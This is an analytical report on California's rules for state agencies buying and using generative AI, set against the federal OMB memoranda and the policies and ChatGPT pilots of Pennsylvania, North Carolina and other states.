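# California's Generative AI Rules for State Agencies Compared with Federal and Other State Policies

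## What must a California agency do before it buys or uses generative AI?

Since March 2024, California has had rules on how its state agencies buy, assess and use generative artificial intelligence (GenAI), which is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code modeled on its training material. The rules apply to conversational systems such as ChatGPT, to writing assistants added to office programs, and to contractors who use such tools in work for the state. A week after California published its first guidelines, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-10, which covered federal agencies' use of all kinds of AI. Other states have their own policies.

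A California agency must put a notice about GenAI in its requests for bids and rate the tool's risk on a state form before it awards a contract. If the rating is moderate or high, the agency must also consult the California Department of Technology (CDT), the state's central IT department, and meet minimum safeguards. It must then supervise the contract and repeat the risk assessment when the tool changes.

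### Origins and legal force

The rules began with Executive Order N-12-23, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 6, 2023. It directed the Government Operations Agency, the Department of General Services (which oversees state purchasing), CDT and the California Cybersecurity Integration Center to issue guidelines on GenAI purchasing, use and training. The guidelines had to address "high-risk scenarios", such as decisions that affect people's access to essential goods and services. CDT, General Services, the Department of Human Resources and the Office of Data and Innovation wrote the guidelines, which the State of California (2024) published in March 2024 as interim guidance. A final policy was to follow in 2025.

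Government Technology reported that from the day the guidelines were published, all solicitations, the documents in which an agency invites bids, had to include a notice requiring vendors to disclose GenAI. The headline of StateScoop's *'Tools, not rules'* (2024), which reflected the idea that the guidelines were there to help departments, was therefore only partly right.

The lasting obligations are now in three manuals. Section 4986 of the State Administrative Manual contains the GenAI policy. The California Department of General Services' *Chapter 2300* (2025) of the State Contracting Manual contains the purchasing procedure. The forms are in the California Department of Technology's *Statewide Information Management Manual (SIMM)*, a collection of standards and templates that agencies "must use" to comply with IT policy. The risk assessment is form SIMM 5305-F.

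State law, which takes precedence over the manuals, encourages adoption as well as caution. Section 11549.65 of the California Government Code (2025) requires every state agency to consider where GenAI could make government more efficient, effective, accessible and equitable, in line with the state's purchasing policies.

An agency's duties depend on how the State Administrative Manual classifies it. Executive branch entities, which answer directly to the governor, are part of a wider group called "state entities", which also includes colleges, universities and offices under separately elected officials. The purchasing, privacy and security rules apply to all state entities, but the rules on testing, staff use, training and the inventory of high-risk systems apply only to the executive branch.

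### What counts as generative AI

California's 2024 guidelines defined GenAI as pretrained models that can generate images, video, audio, text and "derived synthetic content". Under the guidelines, machine learning, decision support, translation, computer vision and chatbots might be related to GenAI, but "they are not GenAI on their own". The rules therefore covered a chatbot built on a large language model but not one that picks from a fixed menu of scripted answers.

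The California Department of General Services' *Definitions* (2025) gives the current wording, which no longer has that exclusion. It follows a state law, Assembly Bill 2885, and covers AI that can generate synthetic content that emulates its training data. The change probably matters little, since a system still has to generate content to qualify. A statistical model that scores benefit applicants and outputs only a number is an "automated decision system" under a separate entry. An agency that buys one has no duties under the GenAI policy, however much the score affects the applicant.

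The guidelines also divided purchases into two kinds. In an intentional purchase, the agency sets out to buy a GenAI product. In an incidental purchase, it sets out to buy something else, and the agency or the vendor then finds that a component uses GenAI. The state told every agency to prepare for incidental purchases by making one executive responsible for monitoring GenAI, sending executives and purchasing staff to training, and reviewing its acceptable-use policy. For an intentional purchase, an agency also had to identify a business need, consult the employees who would use the tool, assess its risks, test it, and set up a team to evaluate it.

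The current definitions list neither term, but the State of California's *Procurement process for GenAI* still has separate routes for contracts in which the agency knows about the GenAI from the beginning and those in which a bidder reveals it later. Both routes lead to the same risk assessment.

### The steps of a purchase

Before it releases a solicitation for a GenAI product, the purchasing office must get the agency's chief information officer (CIO) to confirm that the purchase may proceed. The California Department of General Services says an email is enough, as long as it stays in the contract file.

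The agency must then include a standard disclosure notice in any written solicitation, even if the goods or services have no obvious connection to computing. Purchasing staff may not alter the notice. Bidders must notify the state in writing if they will deliver GenAI, or use it to produce a deliverable in a way that "materially impacts" a state system's functionality, the risk to the state or the performance of the contract. The State Administrative Manual's examples of material impact are writing source code with GenAI, using it to examine non-public data, and using it to draft reports without human review. A bidder who fails to disclose such use may be disqualified.

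The CIO then completes the risk assessment, which must be finished before the award. A privacy assessment on a separate form, SIMM 5310-C, accompanies it. Because the policy covers IT, non-IT and telecommunications purchases, the State Administrative Manual lists exemptions for items such as staplers, mops and office furniture, as well as surplus property, services from the state's own publishing office and online news subscriptions.

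An agency may need to complete a risk assessment even if it doesn't pay for a tool. The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (August 2025 edition) applies the requirement to renewals, systems that agencies build themselves, tools they already had, and free services that interact with state data. An employee who pastes state records into a free chatbot is using a tool that needs an assessment, but reading an AI-written summary at the top of a search page doesn't require one.

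The next steps depend on the rating. If the rating is low, the agency sends CDT the form and proceeds with the purchase, though CDT may still call it in for a consultation. If the rating is moderate or high, the agency must consult CDT before the award. It must also check the vendor against state security rules and two publications from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance on finding and managing AI risks, and SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls. The State Administrative Manual requires the agency to ensure that vendors document how they developed and trained their systems, including where the data came from.

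Every contract includes standard language on GenAI disclosure. Contracts for moderate- and high-risk tools also need GenAI Special Provisions, which the CIO selects case by case in consultation with CDT. The State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language* bars vendors from changing either set of terms without the state's prior approval.

Executive branch agencies that want to test a tool before adopting it must do so in a CDT-approved "sandbox", an environment separate from live systems, and use only public data. Larger IT projects that use GenAI go through a separate planning process, the Project Delivery Lifecycle.

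During the contract, its manager must keep checking the vendor's work for bias, inaccuracies and fabricated content, and must watch for GenAI that the vendor has not reported. The manager must report any such discovery to the CIO. The agency needs a new risk assessment if it turns on GenAI features that the original form did not describe. California's 2024 guidelines required agencies to send contract amendments back to CDT if they added or modified the technology or changed its risk level, but not if they were routine extensions of time or money. This distinction is sensible, but much depends on the contract manager noticing new AI features, because software companies often add them through ordinary updates, with no amendment to prompt a review.

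### How the risk scale works

An agency rates the harm a security failure could cause, the type of data the tool handles, and its own use of the tool. The highest of the three ratings becomes the system's overall rating.

The California Department of Technology (CDT) uses FIPS 199, a federal standard for classifying information systems, for the security rating. The agency's information security officer considers the harm that would result if someone disclosed the information without authorization (a loss of confidentiality), altered or destroyed it (integrity), or interrupted the service (availability). Each gets a rating of low, moderate or high, and here too the most severe one counts. CDT's full scale is roughly as follows.

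| Rating | Harm from a security failure | Data and purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Severe or catastrophic | Personal or confidential information; decisions that affect public safety | Processing medical, financial or biometric data; calculating water treatment ratios |
| Moderate | Serious | Decisions in public programs; other decisions based on output that no expert has verified; public-facing or mission-critical systems | Chatbots; code generation; assessing eligibility for housing or income assistance |
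| Low | Limited | No part in any decision, or a part in decisions where a qualified expert has verified the source data | Grammar correction; summarization; translation; spam filtering |

Suppose a housing agency wants a chatbot that helps residents check whether they qualify for housing aid. The simplest version would explain the published income limits and other conditions, and collect nothing about the person asking. The security officer might reasonably rate the harm from a breach as low, since the information is already public. But the overall rating is moderate because the chatbot is public-facing and deals with eligibility for a public program, and each of those facts puts it in the moderate band.

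Suppose the agency then changes the chatbot so that it takes a resident's name, income and address and assesses whether that person is likely to qualify. The rating rises to high because the chatbot now processes personal information, even if its security rating is low. In CDT's worked example, a system with a low FIPS 199 rating, a moderate use and confidential data is rated high.

Keeping the chatbot's rating at moderate is difficult because agencies must consider users' prompts when they categorize a system's data. Residents who want to know if they qualify will tend to describe their circumstances, even if they are not asked to, and CDT's list of personal information includes names, telephone numbers, financial matters, employment history and statements attributed to an individual. An agency that wants the moderate rating would need a way to block or remove those details.

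Oddly, the chatbot in this example moved from moderate to high risk because personal data was added, even though both versions could lead a resident to conclude wrongly that no help is available and never apply. Newsom's order treated access to essential services as high-risk in itself, whereas CDT rates eligibility for housing aid as moderate unless personal or confidential data is involved. Most real eligibility decisions do involve personal data, so the gap is narrower than the table suggests. It matters most for tools that give general advice.

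Moderate and high ratings require the same safeguards, consultation and special contract terms. The main difference is that executive branch agencies must keep an inventory of their high-risk GenAI uses, which would not include the simpler chatbot. The inventory is used for annual reporting to the Legislature, according to the California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 25-01* (2025).

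### Safeguards and questions for riskier tools

Agencies with a moderate or high rating complete a second part of the form, which opens with 20 mandatory minimum safeguards. A person must verify that the tool's output is accurate. The agency must be able to provide the same level of service if the tool fails, so no public service may depend on it. The agency must also opt out of any feature that would let the vendor train commercial models on the agency's data. Other safeguards concern encryption, multi-factor authentication, keeping cloud data in the United States, and bans on deepfakes and large-scale surveillance of individuals.

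Some items are easier to check than others. An agency can confirm that remote users log in with a second factor, but saying that a system has no "potential to degrade public services" is a very strong prediction about software that is known to make mistakes. The main check on the answers is the consultation, where the California Department of Technology discusses them with the agency. The housing chatbot would also have trouble meeting the human verification requirement, because an employee can review a draft letter before it goes out but nobody can review every reply in a live conversation. Two of the form's sample safeguards, curated answers to frequent questions and rules for passing complex cases to a human, reduce this problem but don't literally meet the requirement.

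After the checklist, the agency answers open questions. On transparency, it must explain how people will know they are dealing with a GenAI system, how anyone could audit the system, and how a member of the public could correct or appeal an error. On oversight, it must describe how it will catch hallucinations (confident but false statements) and detect a change in the tool's risk level. On equity, it must say whether the output makes decisions that affect access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice, and whether the system will affect minors. The form sets no passing mark for these answers and lists none that would rule a tool out, so their effect depends on how CDT evaluates them.

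Residents cannot easily judge completed assessments for themselves, because CDT marks them as confidential and cites two sections of the Government Code that may exempt them from public disclosure. The confidentiality has a security reason, since the forms describe how agencies protect their systems, but it covers the whole form, including the risk rating and the answers on equity and appeals.

Under the State Administrative Manual, a state entity that uses GenAI to communicate with people about government services must say so in a disclaimer, explain how to contact an employee, and let people opt out and speak to a person. State workers in the executive branch must use approved accounts and equipment and verify output before relying on it. They may not present GenAI content as their own work or enter confidential, proprietary or sensitive state data into commercially available GenAI, a phrase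 the state clarified in February 2026.

### Revisions since 2024

CDT first released the risk assessment in January 2024, two months before the guidelines. Agencies then tested the process with CDT during a trial period that ended on July 1, 2024. CDT made small changes to the form that month, adding questions about consultation, agency policies and user training. The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2024) aligned the form with the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a presidential executive order on AI, Newsom's order and the NIST framework. By August 2025 CDT had dropped the two White House documents from that list.

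The 2024 rules required every bidder to fill in a fact sheet, form STD 1000, about GenAI in its offer. Industry Insider, a California government technology trade outlet, reported that state officials assured vendors they would not use the form to disqualify anyone. The state abolished the form in the largest revision of the rules so far, which took effect on February 20, 2025. The California Department of General Services' *Updated Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases* (2025) gave departments until March 20 to comply.

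The California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025) describes the change as shifting the duty of notification to the bidder. A vendor now has to give notice only if it is delivering GenAI or if its use of GenAI would have a material impact, and the vendor makes that judgment initially. This cut paperwork for the many bidders with nothing to report, but it made a bid without a notice harder to interpret, because the company may use no GenAI or may consider its use unimportant.

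The same revision added most of section 4986 and rewrote the risk assessment, with new sections on data types and safeguards. It also implemented three state laws: Senate Bill 896 on transparency and risk assessment in state services, Assembly Bill 2013 on the disclosure of training data, and the bill that supplied the new definitions. The revision was in substance the permanent policy promised in the guidelines for 2025, although CDT did not call it final and has kept amending it.

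The duty to submit a GenAI inventory narrowed in 2025. The 2024 guidelines called for every agency to submit an inventory of all its GenAI uses, intentional and incidental, to CDT. The 2025 policy requires executive branch agencies to submit an inventory of only their high-risk systems, and only when CDT requests it. Agencies must still document all their GenAI systems in their internal security plans.

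In August 2025 CDT began requiring a department's CIO to confirm that its labor relations officer has received and reviewed the assessment. This gives the officer notice of changes that may affect employees' working conditions but no power to stop them, because the officer's approval is not required. The August 2025 edition of SIMM 5305-F appears to be the current one, because the California Department of Technology's *SIMM Changes* (2026) does not list it among the forms revised that February.

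More recent changes have mostly made low-risk purchases easier. The California Department of Technology's *GenAI Risk Assessment for General Office Productivity* (September 2025) is a shorter form for common office tools, with pre-filled categories. The department's *New SIMM 150 GenAI Risk Assessment EZ Forms* (October 2025) announced that an agency could proceed with a purchase once it had submitted the form.

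At the end of June 2026, the California Department of Technology (CDT) went further and opened statewide contracts through which agencies can buy general office GenAI tools on pre-negotiated terms. Under CDT's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* (2026), executive branch agencies that use these contracts for low-risk purposes complete an assessment and keep it on file without sending it to CDT. For moderate-risk uses, they submit the form and CDT decides whether a consultation is needed. Consultation is mandatory only for high-risk uses. Universities, other bodies outside the executive branch and local governments are only "encouraged" to assess the risks before buying through the contracts, which seems inconsistent with section 4986.9, which requires all state entities to complete the form.

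## How do California's rules differ from M-24-10 and the federal rules that replaced it?

A California agency has duties whenever it wants to buy or use a generative AI tool. Under M-24-10, federal agencies had the heaviest duties for AI systems that affected people's rights or safety, whether or not those systems were generative. In April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which kept the focus on effects but dropped several protections for individuals. Since December 2025, federal agencies have also had contract rules for large language models. Those rules apply whatever the tool is for, much as California's do.

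The federal memorandums govern only federal agencies. M-24-10 did not require agencies to impose its safeguards on recipients of federal funding, so it did not cover a federally funded state housing program.

### How M-24-10 worked

Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, issued M-24-10 on March 28, 2024, under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, after taking public comments on a draft. The memo covered AI that agencies developed, used or bought. This included simple statistical models that learned from data, but not software that only followed rules written by people.

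Each agency had 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer, a senior official who would promote AI and manage its risks. Agencies also had to list their AI uses at least once a year, send the list to OMB and post a public version. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to list individual uses.

The agency then had to decide which of its uses were "safety-impacting" or "rights-impacting". The main test was whether the AI's output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action. For rights-impacting AI, the decision had to concern a specific person or organization and have a legal, material or similarly significant effect on matters such as civil liberties, employment, housing or access to government services. A model whose score leads an agency to cut off someone's benefits would meet this test, but a tool that only edits the wording of the letter notifying that person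 would not.

OMB also listed 14 safety-related and 14 rights-related purposes that it presumed to meet the definitions. They included controlling dams and power grids, and screening job applicants. A Chief AI Officer could set the presumption aside for a particular system only after a documented risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within 30 days.

By December 1, 2024, agencies had to apply minimum practices to every covered use or stop using the AI. Before using a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment of its purpose, expected benefits, risks and data. The agency also had to test the system under realistic conditions and have the results reviewed by someone not directly involved in developing it. Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, review it at least once a year, train its operators, decide which actions needed extra human oversight, and describe the system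 in plain language in the public inventory.

Agencies had further duties for rights-impacting AI. They had to check whether the system performed worse for some demographic groups, and stop using it for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. They also had to consult affected communities. If the AI contributed to a decision against someone, such as a denial of benefits, the agency had to notify that person. Where practicable, it also had to offer a human review and a way to opt out of the AI.

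M-24-10 had wide exceptions. It did not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies did not have to follow its minimum practices. At other agencies, a Chief AI Officer could waive a practice that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is loose, and the official who judged it was also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. The main restraint was that agencies had to report each waiver to OMB and, where the law allowed, publish a summary with the reasons.

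### How California's approach compared

California's risk assessment comes before the contract award, whereas M-24-10 required agencies to implement the minimum practices only before they used the AI. A federal agency could therefore buy a system and only later learn that it was not allowed to use it.

M-24-10 offered recommendations on purchasing. For example, agencies "should" obtain documentation on a system's abilities and training data, and "should" consider contract terms that stop vendors from training commercial products on federal data without permission. California requires its agencies to get documentation on training data and, for moderate- and high-risk tools, to opt out of vendor training.

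Federal duties for buying AI followed in October 2024, when OMB issued memorandum M-24-18, which lasted six months. It contained requirements as well as guidance, according to Covington's *OMB Releases Requirements for Responsible AI Procurement by Federal Agencies* (2024). The White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024) lists the memorandum's aims as managing risk and performance, promoting competition among vendors and improving how agencies organized their AI purchases.

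M-24-10 said little specifically about generative AI. One short passage advised agencies to look for beneficial uses and set up safeguards. Another encouraged them to require testing in contracts, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or misleading output.

California's review is also more independent than the one under M-24-10. State agencies consult CDT, a separate department, whereas M-24-10 allowed the independent reviewer to work for the same agency, and OMB relied mostly on reports. But the public sees less of California's review, because CDT treats completed assessments as confidential. Federal agencies had to publish their inventories and summaries of waivers but not their impact assessments. Outsiders could therefore learn that a system existed and what it did, but not necessarily how well it performed in testing.

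M-24-10 gave individuals stronger recourse against bad decisions than California's rules do. It required notice and, where practicable, human review. California's form includes a question about how a member of the public could appeal an error, but it sets no minimum requirement for the agency's answer.

### How far agencies had got by the deadline

On December 17, 2024, shortly after the deadline, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) counted 1,757 uses at 37 agencies. Agencies had identified 227 of them, or 13%, as affecting rights or safety. A later version, OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, raised the total to 2,133 uses and the number identified as affecting rights or safety to 351.

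Most of the covered uses did not fully comply in time. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reported that OMB granted extensions of up to a year for 206 of the original 227. According to the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, a page on the federal chief information officers' website, agencies most often asked for more time to arrange independent evaluations, deal with emerging risks, and complete impact assessments. OMB considered the agencies' reasons, their plans for reducing risk in the meantime, and whether switching off the AI would interrupt critical services.

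Agencies with extensions had still done some of the required work. By December 16, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%, according to *AI in Action*, a progress report on the same website. Protections for individuals were further behind. Only about half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for people to appeal the AI's output or opt out.

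OMB rescinded M-24-10 in April 2025, before any one-year extension had expired, and its replacement gave agencies another 365 days to comply. Agencies with a one-year extension therefore never had to meet M-24-10's full list of requirements.

### What replaced M-24-10

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) merged M-24-10's two covered categories into one, "high-impact AI". Russell Vought issued the memo as OMB director under President Trump on April 3, 2025. It kept Chief AI Officers, governance boards and public inventories, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stressed how much of the earlier structure survived. That is a fair description of the institutions, but the minimum practices changed more.

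| Practice in M-24-10 | Position under M-25-21 |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Remains, with a cost analysis and a signature from the official who accepts the risk |
| Testing before use | Remains |
| Independent evaluation | Now a review within the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Remains, but with no fixed yearly minimum for human review |
| Operator training and human oversight | Remain |
| Human review and appeal | Remain, "when appropriate" |
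| Consultation with affected communities | Now an option for users and the public to send feedback |
| Testing for disparities between demographic groups | No separate requirement; the impact assessment must cover data on protected groups and plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination |
| Notice to people whom a decision harms | Gone |
| Plain-language public notice | Gone |
| Opting out in favor of a human | Gone, except in pilots where possible |

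M-25-21 also exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer approves them, though agencies should still apply the practices where they can. The exemption could matter a lot, since FedScoop reported that most of the uses in the 2025 inventory were in pilots or not yet deployed. The inventory listed 3,611 uses at 56 agencies. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) called this a 105% increase, based on an early count of 1,757 for 2024. The increase was 69% from the later 2024 total of 2,133.

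The list of presumed uses also shrank. FedScoop noted that election integrity and copying a person's voice or likeness without consent were missing from the new examples. A change in wording may have had a larger effect. Under M-24-10, the presumption applied when AI would "control or significantly influence" a listed outcome, and it helped settle whether the AI was a principal basis for the decision. Under M-25-21, the presumption applies only when the AI is a principal basis for the decision.

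M-25-21's list of high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, advised that AI which helps evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) explained OPM's reasoning that if an official independently reviews the supporting data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's own review justifies the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can strongly influence who gets the job by summarizing and recommending candidates, without triggering any of the minimum practices.

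Anex-Ries has the stronger argument. OPM's position makes sense if the official reviews the evidence afresh, but an official with hundreds of applications has a strong incentive to start with the AI's recommendations. M-25-21 itself says that AI can be high-impact even with human oversight. California's scale has a similar weakness, because a tool that informs decisions can be rated low-risk if a qualified expert has verified the source data. But a generative hiring tool would still be rated high-risk in California because it would process applicants' personal information.

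### Federal purchasing rules since 2025

OMB issued M-25-22, which replaced M-24-18, on the same day as M-25-21. MeriTalk reported that agencies must judge early whether a system they plan to buy is likely to have high-impact uses. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* described a ban on training outside AI systems on non-public government data without the agency's consent. It also noted that such directives would bind contractors only after changes to federal acquisition regulations.

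The federal rule closest to California's is M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued on December 11, 2025. It implements a presidential order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" and directs agencies to put two principles into their contracts for large language models. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

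The requirement covers any large language model an agency procures, whatever its intended use, including models inside other software. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report biased output. An agency can ask for more, such as the vendor's own bias tests. It should also be able to end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. In a critique for Lawfare, a national security law publication, Merve Hickok (2026) argued that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and does too little about existing contracts. The first criticism has merit, since most of the evidence an agency sees comes from the company selling the model. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they exercise an option to extend.

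Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy (DOE) took up the principles that May in a letter to its contracting staff (*Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05*, 2026). The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has since written its own AI-specific contract language. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that this language took effect on October 19, 2026, and includes some changes that industry groups had requested.

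### Three tools under both systems

The table shows how the rules would differ for specific tools if a California agency and a federal agency were each adopting them.

| Tool | California | M-24-10 | Federal rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative grammar checker | Low risk; assessment required | Outside the minimum practices | Outside the minimum practices, but M-26-04 contract terms apply if the agency buys a large language model |
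| Housing-aid chatbot | Moderate risk, or high if it handles personal data | Covered only if its output was a principal basis for a decision or action | The same basic test, plus M-26-04 contract terms |
| Non-generative benefits-fraud score | Outside the GenAI rules | Presumed rights-impacting | Presumed high-impact if it is a principal basis for action |

California requires an assessment for the grammar checker, even though the tool makes no decisions about people. M-24-10 required nothing for it except possibly an inventory entry. Under M-26-04, a federal agency that buys a grammar checker built on a large language model must now address truthfulness and neutrality in the contract.

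Whether M-24-10's minimum practices would have covered the chatbot depends on what it tells people. A version that only explains published income limits would probably not have been covered, because it makes no decision about a particular person. A version that tells residents whether they are likely to qualify is more likely to have been covered, because OMB's definition of rights-impacting AI included effects on a person's ability to apply for public housing and social services. If a mistaken "no" discouraged a resident from applying, the agency could not have avoided coverage by arguing that its staff make the real decision later, from a full application.

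California's GenAI rules do not cover the fraud score, although the state separately collects reports on high-risk automated decision systems. But M-24-10 explicitly listed fraud detection. Under the memo, the agency would have had to test the score for unequal performance between groups and notify anyone whose transaction it deemed fraudulent. It would not have had to let people opt out of a system used solely to catch fraud.

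M-25-21 keeps fraud detection on its list of high-impact uses and keeps the chance to appeal, but it drops the notice requirement. An appeal is less useful to someone who doesn't know that software flagged them. OPM's reasoning about hiring could also apply to fraud detection. If an investigator independently reviews each flagged case, an agency might conclude that the score is not high-impact.

### California's 2026 order on vendors

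Governor Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* on March 30, 2026. It could extend California's requirements from individual tools to the companies that sell them. The Department of General Services and CDT had 120 days, until July 28, to recommend new certifications in which companies would explain their policies and safeguards in three areas:

- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent
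- models that display harmful bias, or that lack governance to reduce it
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including free speech, voting, and protection from unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance

The March order asked for recommendations on certifications that "may be incorporated" into state contracting within existing purchasing law, but it did not create a certification. It is unclear whether the departments met the deadline, what they recommended, or whether the state has since adopted any certification. The opening recitals of State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed in September, describe the March order's aims but not its results. They also mention a new law on certifying independent organizations that review AI models for safety risks, which is separate from certifying state vendors.

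A second part of N-5-26 responds to federal purchasing decisions. When the federal government newly designates a company as a supply chain risk, the state's chief information security officer must review the designation. If the officer finds it improper, General Services and CDT will issue guidance so that state agencies can easily keep buying from the company. The officer may also review other federal procurement changes that might improperly restrict purchases, which could include M-26-04. This part of the order took effect immediately, without waiting for the July recommendations.

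The order also called for recommendations, by the same date, on denying state contracts to companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Those decisions would be based on a court's finding, which is stronger evidence than a vendor's description of its own safeguards.

If California adopts a certification on harmful bias, a vendor that sells to both governments and adjusts its model to satisfy California might have to show federal buyers that the change was not ideological. Under M-26-04, a federal agency that wants extra assurance may ask a vendor to disclose any changes it made to a model to comply with another government's regulations.

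## How have Pennsylvania, New York and other states governed the same uses?

Pennsylvania, New York, Kansas and Massachusetts all let state employees use generative AI, but they control it in different ways. Pennsylvania gave ChatGPT to volunteers before offering it more widely. New York's policy covers all kinds of AI, but only systems that could directly affect the public. Kansas sets conditions on everyday use and leaves agencies to enforce them. Massachusetts requires central approval before an agency buys a generative tool.

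| State | Scope | Duties when buying | Central review | What the public sees | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Generative AI | Notice to bidders; risk assessment before award | CDT, mainly for riskier tools | Risk assessments are confidential | State manuals, supported by statute |
| Pennsylvania | Mainly generative AI | Weigh ten values | Office of Administration approves tools | Report on the pilot | Executive order, policies and a union agreement |
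| New York | AI that could directly affect the public | Approval by the agency's leaders; risk assessment | Agencies mostly assess their own systems | Annual inventory | Policy, plus statutes on the inventory and jobs |
| Kansas | All AI | Disclosure and data commitments from contractors | No approval before purchase | Labels on public-facing AI content | Executive branch policy |
| Massachusetts | Generative AI | Advance approval | State chief technology officer | Labels on AI content | Executive branch policy |

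### Pennsylvania's ChatGPT pilot

Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro signed Executive Order 2023-19 in September 2023, the same month Newsom signed California's order. Shapiro's order created a Generative AI Governing Board to oversee policy, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Leads the Way in Responsible, Ethical Use of AI*. Agencies also had to weigh ten core values, such as accuracy, privacy and "employee empowerment", when they developed, bought or deployed generative AI. This duty is looser than California's because an official could weigh accuracy without testing the product.

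In January 2024 Pennsylvania's Office of Administration invited all its employees to try ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for organizations with extra privacy features. It hand-picked the first group from the volunteers, then admitted the rest along with employees of other agencies. Over 12 months, 175 people at 14 agencies received access, and nearly half had never used ChatGPT before. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) draws on surveys every two weeks, an exit survey, focus groups and some interviews.

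Participants mostly used ChatGPT to draft text (36% of reported uses) and to research topics or explore ideas (27%). About 85% had a positive experience. In the exit survey, participants estimated that they used ChatGPT for an average of 35 minutes a day and saved 95 minutes.

The evidence for the 95-minute average, about a fifth of an eight-hour day, is weak. The report has no comparison group and no independent measure of work quality. Only 136 of the 175 participants gave direct feedback, and the report gives no separate response rate for the exit survey. The Commonwealth cautions that the volunteers did not represent its workforce and that people who gave up on ChatGPT may have ignored the surveys. The report also leaves unclear whether the average covers every working day or only the days on which someone used ChatGPT, which matters because 48% of participants were "sporadic" users.

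In a much larger British trial, 20,000 civil servants estimated that an AI assistant saved them only 26 minutes a day, according to *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critique of a New York law on government AI by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank. Different tools and jobs may explain some of the gap, but it would be unwise to estimate total savings by multiplying 95 minutes by the number of state employees.

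The pilot's accounts of errors are in one way better evidence than its time estimates, because participants had checked the output. One participant who asked legal questions found that the court cases ChatGPT cited did not exist or did not contain the law it described. Another found that it had made up the years of experience a lawyer needed for certain state jobs. Participants also had trouble extracting text from PDFs, and some were unsure what data they could enter, even though the state already had rules on this.

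The clearest practical result was that employees used ChatGPT to help consolidate the state's 93 IT policies into 34. Vendors had to comply with these policies, which originally ran to more than 500 pages. Nobody estimated how long the work would have taken without ChatGPT.

North Carolina's state treasurer ran a smaller pilot of ChatGPT between March and June 2025. The NC Department of State Treasurer (2025) reports in *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* that 36 employees at first estimated they saved 15 to 30 minutes a day, and later 30 to 60 minutes or more. The treasurer also credited the pilot with identifying millions of dollars in unclaimed property.

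These results add little support to Pennsylvania's. The treasurer's office had no comparison group and collected 38 surveys, about one per participant, which is too few to track how individuals' savings changed. The office modeled its pilot on Pennsylvania's, and its report follows Pennsylvania's so closely that it attributes a Pennsylvania employee's comment, that ChatGPT "made the final product more fitting for the target audience", to a North Carolina participant. This makes it hard to tell which passages describe North Carolina's own staff.

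### Pennsylvania after the pilot

By April 2026, more than 3,000 Pennsylvania employees at 35 agencies were using generative AI, and another 6,500 had enrolled in the training the state requires before they can use it. These figures come from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government*, which also describes new hiring guidance that allows generative AI for drafting, practicing and summarizing, but not for making hiring decisions or answering interview questions.

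In *How Pennsylvania achieved a successful AI rollout* (Nihill, 2026), Mélanie Terrasse, who heads user research for Pennsylvania's digital services team, says the state looked for the lowest-risk uses first. The Department of Labor & Industry's unemployment chatbots, for example, match each question to an answer that staff have already approved and pass anything else to a person. Because these chatbots don't generate new text, they would probably fall outside California's GenAI rules. They also avoid the housing chatbot's problem with human verification.

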